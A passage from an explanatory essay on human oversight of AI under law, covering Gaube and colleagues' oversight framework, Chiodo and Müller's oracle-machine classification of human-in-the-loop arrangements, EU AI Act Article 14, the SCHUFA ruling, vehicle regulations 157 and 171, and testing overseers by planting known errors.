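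The framework also fills the gap about time. To monitor a system, people need information that is available, noticeable and interpretable, and a warning that comes too late to act on doesn't meet that standard. To intervene, they must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine both monitoring and intervention by rewarding people for accepting the AI's output quickly.

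Several people can share oversight, so the person at the screen doesn't have to catch everything. In one example from radiology, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain patients. This is more realistic than relying on the radiologist alone, because someone who sees one scan at a time may not notice a gradual decline in accuracy.

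Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis. In the hiring case, they identified a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The two people who verify a biometric match could also rely on each other this way. These were planning exercises, so they don't show that overseers catch more errors when an organisation uses the template.

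### Counting the questions put to a person

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-AI arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points and request an answer from an outside source, the oracle. Here the person is the oracle, and a question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results.

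In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions and can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the person answers one question, and that answer becomes the final result. In involved interaction, the person answers more than one, possibly with no fixed limit. For example, a route planner could let a driver accept or reject one route, pick from several, or shape the journey from the beginning.

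Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't satisfy Article 14, because someone who has no influence on the result doesn't provide "effective" oversight. Article 14 lists the ability to override or reverse an output, which supports their reading. However, it requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a stop button might be enough for some systems. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction, which gives the person more chances to see what the machine is doing and to correct it.

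Their categories fit the two sequences imperfectly. They class Uber's test car as trivial monitoring, although its operator could steer and brake. In their model, a stopped machine simply produces no result, whereas a car at 40 mph keeps moving if its software stops. Parallel execution will often count as involved interaction, because people first judge the case and then settle any disagreement. A long exchange in which the person sees every machine suggestion before responding will often count too, so the number of questions doesn't show whether any judgment was independent.

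Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off between explanation and responsibility, which they call unavoidable. More exchanges between the human and the AI reveal more about how a decision was made, but make it harder to identify whose contribution caused a failure. Parallel execution looks like an exception, at least in a simple case. If a hospital records the doctor's answer, the AI's answer and the final choice separately, an investigator can see where the mistake occurred.

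Courts may consider what people actually do, not just the formal arrangement. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's top court applied that rule to credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. Lenders formally made the decisions, but the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. In the terms used by Chiodo and colleagues, an endpoint action had become trivial monitoring.

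### Why bind the company if the person is fallible

The laws that depend on sustained watching seem to require something that experiments show people do badly. One reply is that companies bear most of these duties. Chiodo and colleagues point out that EU law obliges companies to design effective oversight whether or not the overseer causes harm. A provider that must expect lapses has a reason to add better alerts, give people more time, or let them record an answer before they see the machine's.

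Regulation 157 supports this reply. It requires the car to cope with a driver who doesn't respond, so engineers have to design a safe stop, which makes a lapse less likely to kill someone. Regulation 171 has a weaker effect because its warnings deal only with visible distraction. A duty on the company doesn't prevent prosecutors from charging the person, as they did after the Tempe crash.

The duty will change designs only if regulators can tell whether a system allows good oversight or merely comes with a manual and a stop button. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to test because the legal criteria are hard to measure. For screening and inspection, a regulator could require companies to plant known errors among the AI's results, much as airports do with fake weapons, and to report how many the overseers correct in time. For cars, the regulator would have to rely on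 test tracks and simulators, despite their limits.
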